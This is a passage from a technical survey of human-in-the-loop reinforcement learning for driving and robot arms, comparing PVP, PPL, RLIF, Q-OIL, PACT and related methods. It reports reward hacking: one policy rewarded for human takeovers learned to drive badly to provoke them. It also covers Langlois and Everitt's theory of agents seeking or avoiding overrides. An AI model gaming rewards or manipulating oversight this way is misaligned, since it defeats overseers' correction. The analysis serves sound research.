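If the horizon *L* is too short, the comparisons miss the dangerous states, and if it is too long, the copied action no longer suits the predicted state. In MetaDrive, success rose as *L* went from 2 steps to 4 (0.4 seconds), then levelled off and eventually fell. TD learning reaches much further back, since an action ten steps before a takeover can still score 0.90, but it passes on only a score, not a suggested action.

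Cai and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the human one:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon + 4(\beta M + \log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta M^2}{8}} + 2\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

*J* is the total discounted reward a policy would earn under a reward function that the learner never sees. Two of the terms depend on the horizon. δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits, and a longer horizon should reduce it. δ_pref measures how much the stored action pairs differ from the pairs the person and the policy would give if asked in each predicted state, and a longer horizon increases it. Both range from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

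The other symbols matter less here. ε is how much worse the trained policy fits the comparisons than the human policy does. *U* is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, and *M* (not the earlier *M*) limits how strongly either policy can favour one action over another.

The formula explains why a medium horizon should work best, but it can't be used to predict a success rate. With β at 0.1 and ε at 0, the square root exceeds 1 once δ_pref is above about 0.07, which makes the limit larger than *U*/(1 − γ), a value no policy could exceed anyway. In driving, the exact same state hardly ever recurs, so both distances, taken literally, would be close to 1.

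### PPL against PVP

Cai and colleagues compared the two methods on driving and on two tasks for a simulated robot arm, wiping a whiteboard and fitting a metal ring over a peg.

| Task and supervisor | PPL success | Steps by supervisor / total | PVP success | Steps by supervisor / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, people | 0.76 | 2,900 / 10,000 | 0.46 | 4,900 / 10,000 |
| MetaDrive, program | 0.80 | 1,200 / 6,000 | 0.56 | 2,500 / 10,000 |
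| Wiping, program | 0.80 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.58 | 2,300 / 4,000 |
| Ring on peg, program | 0.51 | 48,000 / 200,000 | 0.35 | 49,000 / 200,000 |

PPL did better on every task, usually with much less help. Displaying the predicted path could have helped the human supervisors intervene earlier, independently of the training loss. But in MetaDrive, the program followed the same takeover rule with every method and PPL still led by 0.24, so the display can't be the whole explanation.

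The driving comparison covers only the beginning of training. In Peng and colleagues' own MetaDrive experiment, PVP reached 0.857 after 40,000 steps. PPL clearly learns faster, but these results don't show that it ends up driving better.

PPL tolerates poor predictions fairly well. When Cai and colleagues replaced the simulator's forecasts with a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, success fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. Bad corrections may be a bigger problem, because the method assumes that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best action. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations, judged by the same separately trained value function. PPL would copy a clumsy correction into four more states. PVP would also label it +1, but TD learning would pass back only the score, not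 the action.

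## Why label values instead of giving rewards?

Peng and colleagues considered a more obvious alternative to PVP's value labels. It leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and turns each takeover into rewards: +1 for what the person does and −1 for what the policy was about to do. The −1 was impossible to use, and training with the +1 alone produced a policy that drove badly.

### Rewarding the person's driving

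In a preliminary experiment, the policy received a reward of +1 for every step the person drove. Peng and colleagues report that the policy learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. Driving badly made the person take over, which earned the policy +1 at every step, so it kept driving badly.

This incentive is strong. With γ at 0.99, a 30-step takeover earns about 26 points of discounted reward, and the mistake that triggers it is worth nearly as much. Driving well earns nothing because nobody takes over. Copying the person doesn't help either, because if the policy makes the person's turn by itself, the person doesn't take over, and the turn that earned reward during a takeover now earns 0 in the same state.

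A reward of −1 for the overridden action might have balanced this, but a Bellman update requires the state that an action led to, and the car never carried out the overridden action. To observe that state, the car would have to carry out an action that the person had just prevented, perhaps because it was dangerous.

PVP trains the critic to score the overridden action at −1, so the value label needs no next state. This amounts to treating the action as if it had earned a reward of −1 and ended the drive immediately. That is nearly true of an action that would have caused a crash, but not of a turn that was slightly too late.

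### Adding the simulator's reward

Rewards and labels can also be combined. Peng and colleagues tested a version of PVP that also received the simulator's hand-written reward. Its success rate was 0.755 in MetaDrive, compared with 0.857 for plain PVP, and 0.467 in CARLA, compared with 0.73. They write that the reward brought no significant improvement, but the success rate was lower with it in both simulators.

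In MetaDrive, the version with the reward did crash less often than plain PVP, 0.77 versus 0.90 times per test drive and 30 versus about 77 times during training. The results for this version don't include the spread across repeated runs, so the difference in MetaDrive success could be partly due to chance. The drop in CARLA is larger, but the person drove only 4,400 steps there instead of 6,600, so the policy had a third fewer labels.

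Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another possible explanation is the mismatch in scale that Jiang and colleagues suspected in their Atari tests. MetaDrive gives one point per metre, and a car at 36 km/h covers a metre per step, so the discounted reward for a long drive approaches 100. If the reward enters the TD loss unscaled and both losses have equal weight, a +1 label pulls the score of the human action down to about 50, while a similar unlabelled action stays near 100. Rewards and labels may therefore still be compatible if their scales are matched first.

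### Does PVP have the same incentive?

PVP has no reward for human control, but it still passes value back from takeovers to earlier actions. In the previous section's simplified calculation, which is not from the PVP paper, an action that leads to a takeover scores about 0.98, while one that starts a perfect unaided drive scores 0 if there are no labelled states on the way. If those scores are right, the policy should choose the action that leads to a takeover.

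However, unlike the +1 reward, PVP's scores don't depend on who is driving, so PVP attracts the policy to situations that people have demonstrated, whether or not anyone takes over. At worst, the policy might learn to swerve and then recover neatly, which is bad driving even though the car could still reach its destination.

The labels may have helped keep even this from happening in the experiments, because they limit what a takeover can be worth. Under the +1 reward, a second 30-step takeover would add many more points. In PVP, scores near labelled states level off just below 1, so the policy gains almost nothing by provoking more takeovers.

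The demonstrations at the start probably matter more. Because Peng and colleagues advised participants to do all the driving in the first one or two episodes, the human buffer contains a lot of ordinary driving. An action that leads to a demonstrated stretch of open road is also worth about 0.98, so a mistake doesn't score higher. The critic will give similar scores on new roads that resemble the demonstrated ones, and perfect driving may hardly ever score 0.

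The −1 labels can generalise too. The action overridden at the start of a takeover is usually close to the mistake that caused the takeover, so its −1 label probably also lowers the mistake's score, even though the mistake's TD target is 0.98.

Peng and colleagues say that takeovers became sparser as the policy learned, the opposite of what one would expect if the policy were provoking them. The high success rates also come from tests without a person. This evidence rules out a collapse like the one in the preliminary experiment, but not a weaker tendency to make mistakes that the policy can correct. PVP's policies crashed 0.90 times per test drive in MetaDrive, compared with 0.39 for the human driver, but these figures don't show whether the extra crashes came from that tendency or from ordinary incompetence. A better test, which the PVP paper's ablations don't include, would be to leave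 out the initial demonstrations and see whether takeovers still become rarer.

### When a rescue makes the mistake look good

In 2026, several groups studied versions of this problem on robot arms. Unlike PVP, their methods use a task reward, typically one point for success.

Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues developed alongside their study of supervisors, adds a bonus *b* for every step under human control. The bonus is meant to encourage the robot to act similarly to people without forcing it to copy them exactly. With a single critic, this would recreate the +1 exploit. For example, if *b* is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the bonuses from a 30-step takeover add up to about 2.6, which is more than the reward for completing the task.

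Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here *a′* is the policy's choice in the next state, and *I* is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The actor is trained on the second, "optimistic" critic and a small behavioural cloning term. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The bonus therefore raises the score of each human action by 0.1 without raising the score of the mistake before the takeover.

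Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the split on three simulated tasks with a program as the supervisor, varying the bonus *b* from 0.01 to 0.5. With two critics, success stayed about the same across that range. With one critic, success fell as the bonus grew, and learning failed when the bonus was high. In a small example, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with help from an imperfect expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. With two, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it.

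On two real tasks for a two-armed robot, Q-OIL did better than BC+RL, which is the same method with *b* set to 0. It put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent for BC+RL, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. The person also controlled fewer of its training steps, 18.1 per cent in the bottle task and 10.7 per cent in the pouring task, compared with 25.2 and 23.8 per cent for BC+RL. However, there were only ten test attempts at pouring, and these comparisons test the effect of the bonus rather than the second critic.

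This solution doesn't work for PVP. Q-OIL can stop the bonus from spreading because its task critic still has a reward to propagate to earlier states, but PVP can only propagate its labels.

A rescue can make a mistake look good even without a bonus. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the wrong socket, a person steers it back and plugs in the cable, and the attempt earns one point. If success comes 40 steps after the mistake, the discounted return recorded for the mistake is about 0.67. This is a reasonable estimate if someone will always be there to help, but it is too high for a robot that will later work alone.

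Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove this undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

1. A small network learns from 20 successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
2. In successful attempts that included a takeover, PACT searches for a stretch before the takeover in which the estimated progress fell.
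3. PACT compares the critic's scores for the policy's action and the human action at the takeover. If the policy's action scores higher, the difference becomes the correction.
4. PACT subtracts the correction from the TD targets in the bad stretch, in full at the end of the stretch and less towards its beginning.

PACT's correction is 0 if the critic already prefers the human action. This makes some sense because, in TD learning, the target for the last unaided step uses the score of the policy's own next action, so the rescue inflates that target only if the critic also overrates what the policy would have done at the takeover. But the critic can rank the two actions correctly and still overrate the policy's. If the human action scores 0.8 and the policy's action scores 0.7 even though it would have failed, the mistake before the takeover keeps most of its undeserved credit.

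Across five tasks on a real robot arm, PACT succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, an earlier system that combines a task reward with demonstrations and takeovers. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. PACT also trains the actor directly to move towards human actions and away from overridden ones, so the corrected values may account for only part of the improvement.

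Some methods leave the inflated values in place and still work well. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) trains its critic directly on the recorded returns, which gives a mistake full credit for the rescue that followed. The robot learned to plug in a USB connector with 99 per cent success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100 per cent.

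Discounting may explain why the inflation did so little harm. The only reward comes at the end, and a mistake delays it, so the critic should still rank the direct route higher even if it overrates the mistake. In Wang and Wang's method, the actor imitates its own action or a recorded one, whichever scores higher, so the ranking matters more than the exact values.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out the inflation in Wang and Wang's approach. They also consider PACT's remedy incomplete, because human actions can remain undervalued even when they rank above the policy's. Their method trains a separate value function on successful human experience and penalises the main critic for scoring a human-like "reference action" below that function's estimate. A second loss applies to up to ten unaided steps before each takeover and pushes the score of the robot's action below that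 of the reference action. People can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which trains the critic to value it as if success were no longer possible.

This method succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of attempts on five tasks. When the researchers removed the value guidance, success on the hardest task, routing two branches of a cable, fell from 95.0 to 46.7 per cent. That change removed both the lower limit from human experience and the penalty for steps before a takeover, so we can't tell which mattered more. HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 16.7 per cent of attempts on any of these tasks, although it eventually reached 100 per cent in Wang and Wang's experiments. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the task, the set-up and the training time, so the size of the improvement over HIL-SERL is a poor measure of how much harm inflated values do.

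### Penalising the step before a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, uses a penalty instead of the +1 reward. The last action before a takeover earns −1, and every other step earns 0, including the steps the person drives. The robot carried out that last action, so its next state is in the log. RLIF therefore avoids the problem that ruled out a −1 reward for the overridden action.

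RLIF doesn't assume that the person's correction is good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to slam on the brakes, and PVP would label the braking +1. RLIF instead trains the car to avoid getting so close to a collision. An action ten steps before the takeover has a value of about −0.91 if none of the policy's actions in between would prevent the takeover.

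To compare the incentives, imagine a car that is 50 steps from its destination. It can drive there unaided, or it can make a mistake that triggers a 30-step takeover and arrive 30 steps later. Nobody has demonstrated the rest of the road. With γ at 0.99 and a separate score for every state and action, the two choices have these values:

| Training signal | Mistake followed by a takeover | Driving well unaided |
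|---|---|---|
| +1 reward for each human step | 25.8 | 0 |
| PVP's labels | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 point on arrival, using recorded returns | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| RLIF's −1 before a takeover | −1 | 0 |

Only the first two signals favour the mistake, and PVP's labels do so much less strongly than the +1 reward.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF mainly in simulation, with trained programs as the supervisors. In the main setting, the supervisor used a separate value function to compare its own action with the policy's. If its own action scored higher by some margin, it took over with a high probability, such as 95 per cent. In another setting, it took over at random. The table shows the results with the weakest supervisors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a very good expert.

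| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, RLIF's policies performed far better than the supervisors that trained them, while HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, did much worse. But the comparison gave RLIF an advantage. HG-DAgger's supervisor took over when its action differed enough from the policy's, while RLIF's takeovers were based on a value function that could be much better than the supervisor's own actions. Luo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can often recognise a mistake they couldn't correct well themselves. When they made the value function less accurate, RLIF's performance fell.

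The score of 75 for hopping with random takeovers is odd, because random takeovers carry no information about which actions are bad. The training data included a small set of recordings from the start, which may have helped. The result also varied between runs by about 29 points either way.

Using RLIF with a real person and a real robot arm, Luo and colleagues reached 100 per cent success at inserting a peg after 20 minutes and 95 per cent at unfolding a cloth. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise a simulated robot on two tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps they allowed. This may be because, in their study of supervisors, people tended to take over after a stretch of stalled progress rather than after a single bad action.

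### What an agent learns by avoiding takeovers

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy trained with RLIF can fall short of the best possible one:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*V*\* is the value of the best policy under the true reward, which is hidden from the learner, and *V*^π̃ is the value of the policy RLIF learns. *V*^exp is the value of the supervisor's own behaviour, and *V*^ref is the value of the policy the supervisor uses as a standard when deciding whether to take over. δ is how much worse the learned policy's action must be than the standard's before the supervisor takes over, and ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor and the standard.

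Because of the minimum, the first term is small if the supervisor has high standards, even if they drive too poorly to meet them. The second term is the possible shortfall added by the supervisor's tolerance. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the second term is 5.

The proof assumes that the timing of takeovers follows this rule, and that the supervisor would never need to take over from their own policy. It also treats every policy that minimises takeovers as equally good. The learner receives no penalty for behaviour the supervisor doesn't interrupt, whether the supervisor likes it, barely accepts it or fails to notice it.

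If a safety driver takes over only when a crash seems likely, RLIF could produce a car that crawls along or never sets off, since a parked car triggers no takeovers. A driver who also takes over when the car dawdles would prevent this. If a driver doesn't notice that the car passes cyclists too closely, RLIF doesn't penalize this.

Adding a task reward gives the agent a goal besides avoiding takeovers. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for success with a penalty for the steps before a takeover. The penalty is largest for the last step and shrinks for earlier ones, because it is less clear that they contributed to the problem. This spreads the penalty over more steps than in RLIF, which suits a supervisor who reacts late.

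Res-HIL applies the penalty only to the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for success. For example, if the last three steps before a takeover carry penalties of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, each takeover subtracts 0.175. Six takeovers would subtract 1.05, more than a success worth one point, and the robot might do better by failing quickly. If only the first three takeovers count, the total penalty stops at 0.525. Res-HIL also penalises failed attempts, which further reduces any advantage of failing quickly. Iavorskaia and colleagues report that the takeover penalty made training substantially more efficient, but that direct imitation of human corrections was critical to performance.

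### Reward, value or advantage?

These design choices rest on an older question about what human feedback measures. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this signal for each action, so Teegavarapu and colleagues describe TAMER as learning a reward predictor. But the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up predictions over future steps, on the assumption that the person has already taken the consequences into account. The agent therefore uses the predicted feedback much like a Q-value.

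Knox and Stone later found a good reason for this. In a 2012 paper on discounting, they reported that people tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent that adds up praise over a long future can gain more by going round in circles than by finishing the task. The +1 reward for human control caused a similar problem, because the agent could collect it for as long as it kept driving badly.

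COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), starts from the finding that people judge an action relative to how the agent currently behaves. A clumsy turn may earn praise from a trainer whose agent has never turned before, and criticism later. As Peng and colleagues note, COACH therefore treats feedback as a sign of *advantage*, which is the difference between the value of an action and the value of the state under the current policy:

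$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action can have a high advantage in a terrible state, as long as the policy would normally do something worse.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied systems that learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. If people judge a clip by how far it departs from the best possible behaviour, the system learns something closer to an advantage than to a reward. Designers have to prevent small errors from adding up and rewarding the system for staying in a loop, but once they do, using the learned advantage as a reward does surprisingly little harm. Knox and colleagues still argue that directly choosing the action with the highest advantage is simpler and better.

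A takeover seems best read as a signal about advantage. It suggests that the person's action is better than the policy's in that state, but not that the state itself is good. PVP nevertheless turns this comparison into values. Steering away from a wall at the last moment gets the same +1 as driving on an open road, although a true value function would score the first much lower. TD learning then passes the +1 back to the action that brought the car close to the wall.

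If PVP treated the labels strictly as advantages, it would have no basis for ranking one state above another, and TD learning would have nothing useful to pass back. PVP performs much worse without TD learning, so treating the labels as values evidently helps, even though it is hard to justify in principle. It should work best if the person has demonstrated plenty of ordinary driving, because then most high-scoring states are ones a good driver would want to be in.

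### Learning when someone else can change the action

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt (2021) give a more general theory of the incentives to seek or avoid takeovers. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning with a rule that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the state and the policy. For example, the rule could describe a safety driver who sometimes overrides the car. They show that some common algorithms completely ignore these modifications, while others avoid, to varying degrees, the ones that reduce their reward.

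Whether an algorithm learns to plan around overrides depends on how it uses its experience. If it tries out whole policies and keeps the ones with the highest total reward, every override that changes the total also affects which policy it keeps. Q-learning can behave differently if it records the action actually executed, because its target still assumes that the best next action will go ahead as chosen. Overrides then affect which data it collects, but it doesn't plan around them.

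PVP's TD loss has the same form, so the possibility of an override doesn't by itself train the policy to seek or avoid one. This holds only if an action's reward is the same no matter who chose it. The +1 reward for human control violated that condition, and RLIF violates it deliberately by penalizing takeovers. PVP's labels come closer to satisfying it, because the person's action keeps its +1 when the policy makes the same choice unaided. Takeovers still determine which states have labels, and through TD learning they affect which states the policy is trained to reach.

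## How well does it work with real people and robots?

Peng and colleagues recruited five college students to supervise PVP. All five had a driving licence and experience with video games, and each practised until completing at least ten successful runs. They then trained agents with several methods in random order, so that no method would benefit from their growing skill. PVP's agents never received the simulator's reward and drove without help in the tests.

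### Results in four simulators

In MetaDrive, agents trained on 50 scenes with heavy traffic and were tested on 50 new ones. The table shows the results for supervisors using a keyboard. For comparison, TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic, a similar algorithm with a stochastic policy) learned from the hand-written reward without a supervisor.

| Method | Human steps / total steps | Crashes in training (per 1,000 steps) | Crashes per test drive | Success rate |
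|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 / 40,000 | 77 (1.9) | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 / 45,000 | 52 (1.2) | 1.46 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19,200 / 40,000 | 130 (3.3) | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 / 51,000 | 56 (1.1) | 1.98 | 0.045 |
| TD3 | 0 / 1,000,000 | 1,740 (1.7) | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| SAC | 0 / 1,000,000 | 2,760 (2.8) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Human driver | 30,000 / 30,000 | 39 (1.3) | 0.39 | 0.97 |

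PVP trained for 40,000 steps, or about 67 minutes of driving at ten steps a second, and the student drove for 24 of those minutes. With Intervention Weighted Regression, the student drove for an hour, and the agent succeeded about half as often as PVP's. TD3 trained for 25 times as many steps as PVP but reached the destination less often. SAC came close to PVP's success rate, but its results varied by ±0.18 between runs, compared with ±0.04 for PVP.

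After 24,000 training steps in CARLA, which took about half an hour, PVP reached the destination in 73 per cent of test drives. Intervention Weighted Regression managed 60 per cent, HG-DAgger 47 and HACO 40, while TD3 never arrived even after a million steps. If each figure comes from about 15 test drives, PVP's lead over Intervention Weighted Regression amounts to two drives. The difference in distance is clearer, since PVP covered 92 per cent of the route on average and Intervention Weighted Regression 69. PVP didn't save work for the supervising student, who drove 6,600 steps with PVP, 5,700 with Intervention Weighted Regression and 4,800 with HACO. CARLA also has no separate test roads, so we can learn little from these results about driving in a new town.

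The third simulator was the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where agents trained on two scenes and were tested on a third. Training lasted 16 minutes, and the human drove for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. In the grid world MiniGrid, where the agent must find and open a door to reach its goal, PVP solved the task but DQN, the algorithm it modifies there, did not.

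DQN gets a reward only at the goal, so it has to find the whole sequence of actions by chance, while a person can just walk through the door. The last two comparisons therefore show how much human help matters, but not that PVP uses it better than other methods, because Peng and colleagues compared PVP only with ordinary reinforcement learning on those tasks.

### Fewer crashes in training, more in testing

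Peng and colleagues asked the students to get the car to its destination safely. If the proxy value function captured this goal, the agents trained with PVP should rarely crash.

PVP crashed about 77 times during training and TD3 crashed 1,740 times. PVP's total was lower because it needed much less training. Per 1,000 steps, PVP crashed slightly more often than TD3, 1.9 times compared with 1.7, while the human driving alone crashed 1.3 times. Shorter training is still a real benefit because it puts anyone nearby in less danger. TD3 also probably crashed more often early in training than its average over a million steps suggests, so the supervisor may have made PVP's early training safer.

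The number of separate crashes may be lower than all these figures. According to the PVP paper's appendix, the simulator adds one to the count for every step in which the car is in a collision, so a half-second scrape could count as five crashes.

When PVP's agents drove alone, they crashed almost twice as often as TD3's and more than twice as often as the human. TD3's agents drove only about a tenth less distance than PVP's, judging by total reward, so distance can't explain much of the difference in crashes between the two. PVP's agents still crashed less often than those trained with the other three methods that learned from a supervisor.

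TD3 may have been safer because its reward included a penalty for every crash, while PVP could learn about danger only from takeovers. If the student reacted too late, the crash got no label, like any other step the car drove unaided. A crash doesn't necessarily end the drive in MetaDrive, so if the car scraped a barrier and then continued down a familiar road, PVP could score the scrape almost the same as a clean pass. If the student reacted in time, PVP got no data from the states just before the crash, which is the gap that PPL is meant to fill.

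PVP's success rate was 88 per cent of the human's, but it had 2.3 times as many crashes. The proxy seems to have captured the wish to arrive much better than the wish to avoid crashes. One likely reason is that a person demonstrates the wish to arrive at nearly every step, while the wish to avoid crashes affects their driving only now and then.

### What the supervisors thought

The students also rated each method from 1 to 5 on compliance (whether the agent did what they intended), performance (whether it learned fast and solved the task), and stress (how tiring it was to train). Higher is better on all three, so a 5 for stress means the student felt relaxed.

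| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

PVP came first on every question, but its lead over Intervention Weighted Regression on stress is negligible for such a small group. HACO's low stress score fits the complaints about its jerky steering. Some averages, such as 3.7, can't come from five whole-number ratings, so students may have rated some methods more than once.

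The compliance rating comes from the study's only direct question about intent. However, the questionnaire's example of good compliance is an agent that drives like the student, so that the student doesn't need to take over. This encourages students to rate how closely the agent's driving resembles their own. A student who habitually passes parked cars too closely might give a 5 to an agent that does the same, even though the student wants to drive safely. The students were also rating agents they had just trained, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method was used for each agent.

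### PVP4Real: two robots in 15 minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP for physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the ±1 labels, the two buffers and the TD loss without rewards. The main change is in the actor's loss:

$$J(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)}\big[\log \pi_\phi(a_h \mid s)\big]$$

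The first term trains the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly, as in PVP. The second is behavioural cloning on the steps from takeovers, and it grows as the human action *a*ₕ becomes less likely under the policy. PVP's critic can lead the actor to steer more sharply than the person did, and the cloning term discourages this.

The researchers first tested PVP4Real in MetaDrive with a trained program as the supervisor, which let them repeat every experiment eight times with different random seeds. The supervisor itself reached its destination in about 80 per cent of drives. PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, and with less help. Its advantage over PVP was that it needed fewer interventions.

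That advantage is hard to interpret because the program took over whenever the policy chose an action that the program would choose with a probability below 0.05. It would therefore override even harmless actions if they were unusual. Fewer takeovers in this test mean that the policy imitates the program more closely, which the cloning term trains it to do, but not necessarily that it drives better.

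The real-world tests used a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. In the navigation task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. In the following task, both robots had to stay between one and five metres behind a walking person. Existing tracking software located the person in the camera image.

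Each training session had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision. The whole session finished within 15 minutes. The baseline was a policy trained to imitate about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. Every success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Test | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| **Corridor, delivery robot** | | |
| Moving straight | 0.25 | 1.00 |
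| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Avoiding a walking person | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Emergency stop | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| **Following, delivery robot** | | |
| Straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left curve | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right curve | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sudden stop | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| **Following, Go2** | | |
| Straight line | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Left curve | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Right curve | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sharp turn | 0.00 | 1.00 |
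| Sudden stop | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The sharp turn is the most interesting result because nobody had demonstrated it in training. The person walks off at a right angle and may leave the camera's view. A competent demonstrator rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloned policy had little or no data on what to do when that happens. PVP4Real's policy lost the person during training, and the supervisor's corrections showed it how to recover. In the corridor, the cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. Both failures are examples of the drift that takeovers are supposed to prevent.

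These results show that the approach can work with noisy cameras and real motors. They don't show how much the proxy value function contributes, because the only other method tested on the robots was cloning from demonstrations. A comparison with HG-DAgger would have helped, because it would also have collected corrections after the robot lost the person, but without value labels. 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, which would be high for an emergency stop. The researchers report no repeated training runs on the robots, so another session or supervisor might have produced a worse policy.

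### Tests by other researchers

Li, Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University (2025) reran PVP in *From Learning to Mastery*, using a steering wheel, 20 training scenes, 10 test scenes and 50,000 steps. Cai and colleagues also reran PVP, with five students, to compare it with PPL, but stopped after 10,000 steps. The table compares the success rates in MetaDrive.

| Method | Peng and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
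|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.857 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 0.465 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.045 | 0.30 | – |
| HACO | 0.139 | – | 0.11 |

PVP did best of these four methods in all three experiments. The Tianjin result is more valuable confirmation than the result from Cai and colleagues, who work in the laboratory that developed PVP. The Tianjin result is also almost identical to the 0.81 that Peng and colleagues got with a steering wheel. But PVP's lead over Intervention Weighted Regression shrank from 0.39 to 0.10 in Tianjin, so the original comparison may have exaggerated how much the value labels improve success. PVP still needed much less help there, with 15,700 human steps compared with 37,100.

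PVP also had far fewer crashes in the Tianjin tests, averaging 0.65 per drive compared with 4.00 for Intervention Weighted Regression. Intervention Weighted Regression still reached its destination 70 per cent of the time, so a drive with crashes can evidently count as a success.

Cai and colleagues compared PVP with a stronger competitor, ThriftyDAgger, in which the computer requests help based on a measure of its own confidence. ThriftyDAgger reached a success rate of 0.45 with 3,200 human steps, while PVP reached 0.46 with 4,900. So early in training, PVP had no clear advantage over a method without a proxy value function.

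### Newer versions and rivals

Li, Wang and colleagues ran PVP mainly as a baseline for their own version, H-DSAC. H-DSAC's critic predicts a mean and a spread for each action's value instead of a single score, and its labels are +1 and −1 with no spread. H-DSAC's success rate of 0.83 is too close to PVP's to count as an improvement, but it crashed about half as often, 0.31 times per test drive compared with 0.65. It got these results with a stochastic policy, so randomness was probably not the only reason the stochastic version of PVP did badly in Peng and colleagues' CARLA experiment.

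*From Learning to Mastery* lists 0.39 crashes per drive for a human driver, which would make H-DSAC safer than a person, but the comparison may not be fair. The human's success and crash rates are exactly the same as in the PVP paper, even though the scenes differ, so Li, Wang and colleagues may have taken them from there.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained H-DSAC on a real vehicle on campus roads with pedestrians, bicycles and other cars. Training took 100,000 steps. They put this at about two hours, though at ten steps a second it would be closer to three. Takeovers became less frequent, increased when the supervisors introduced busier traffic at around 50,000 steps, and then declined again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its training route unaided, and it later handled a second route that included a busy intersection. They give no success rate or number of test drives, so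 the experiment shows that such training is possible but not how reliably the trained vehicle drives.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) labels value distributions in the same way and adds a second value network to estimate confidence in the policy. The spread of these distributions differs from the uncertainty about human wishes that Stuart Russell recommends. Both methods label the human action as exactly +1, which trains the critic to reduce the spread for that action towards zero. The spread therefore becomes smallest for the actions people took, including any that were mistakes.

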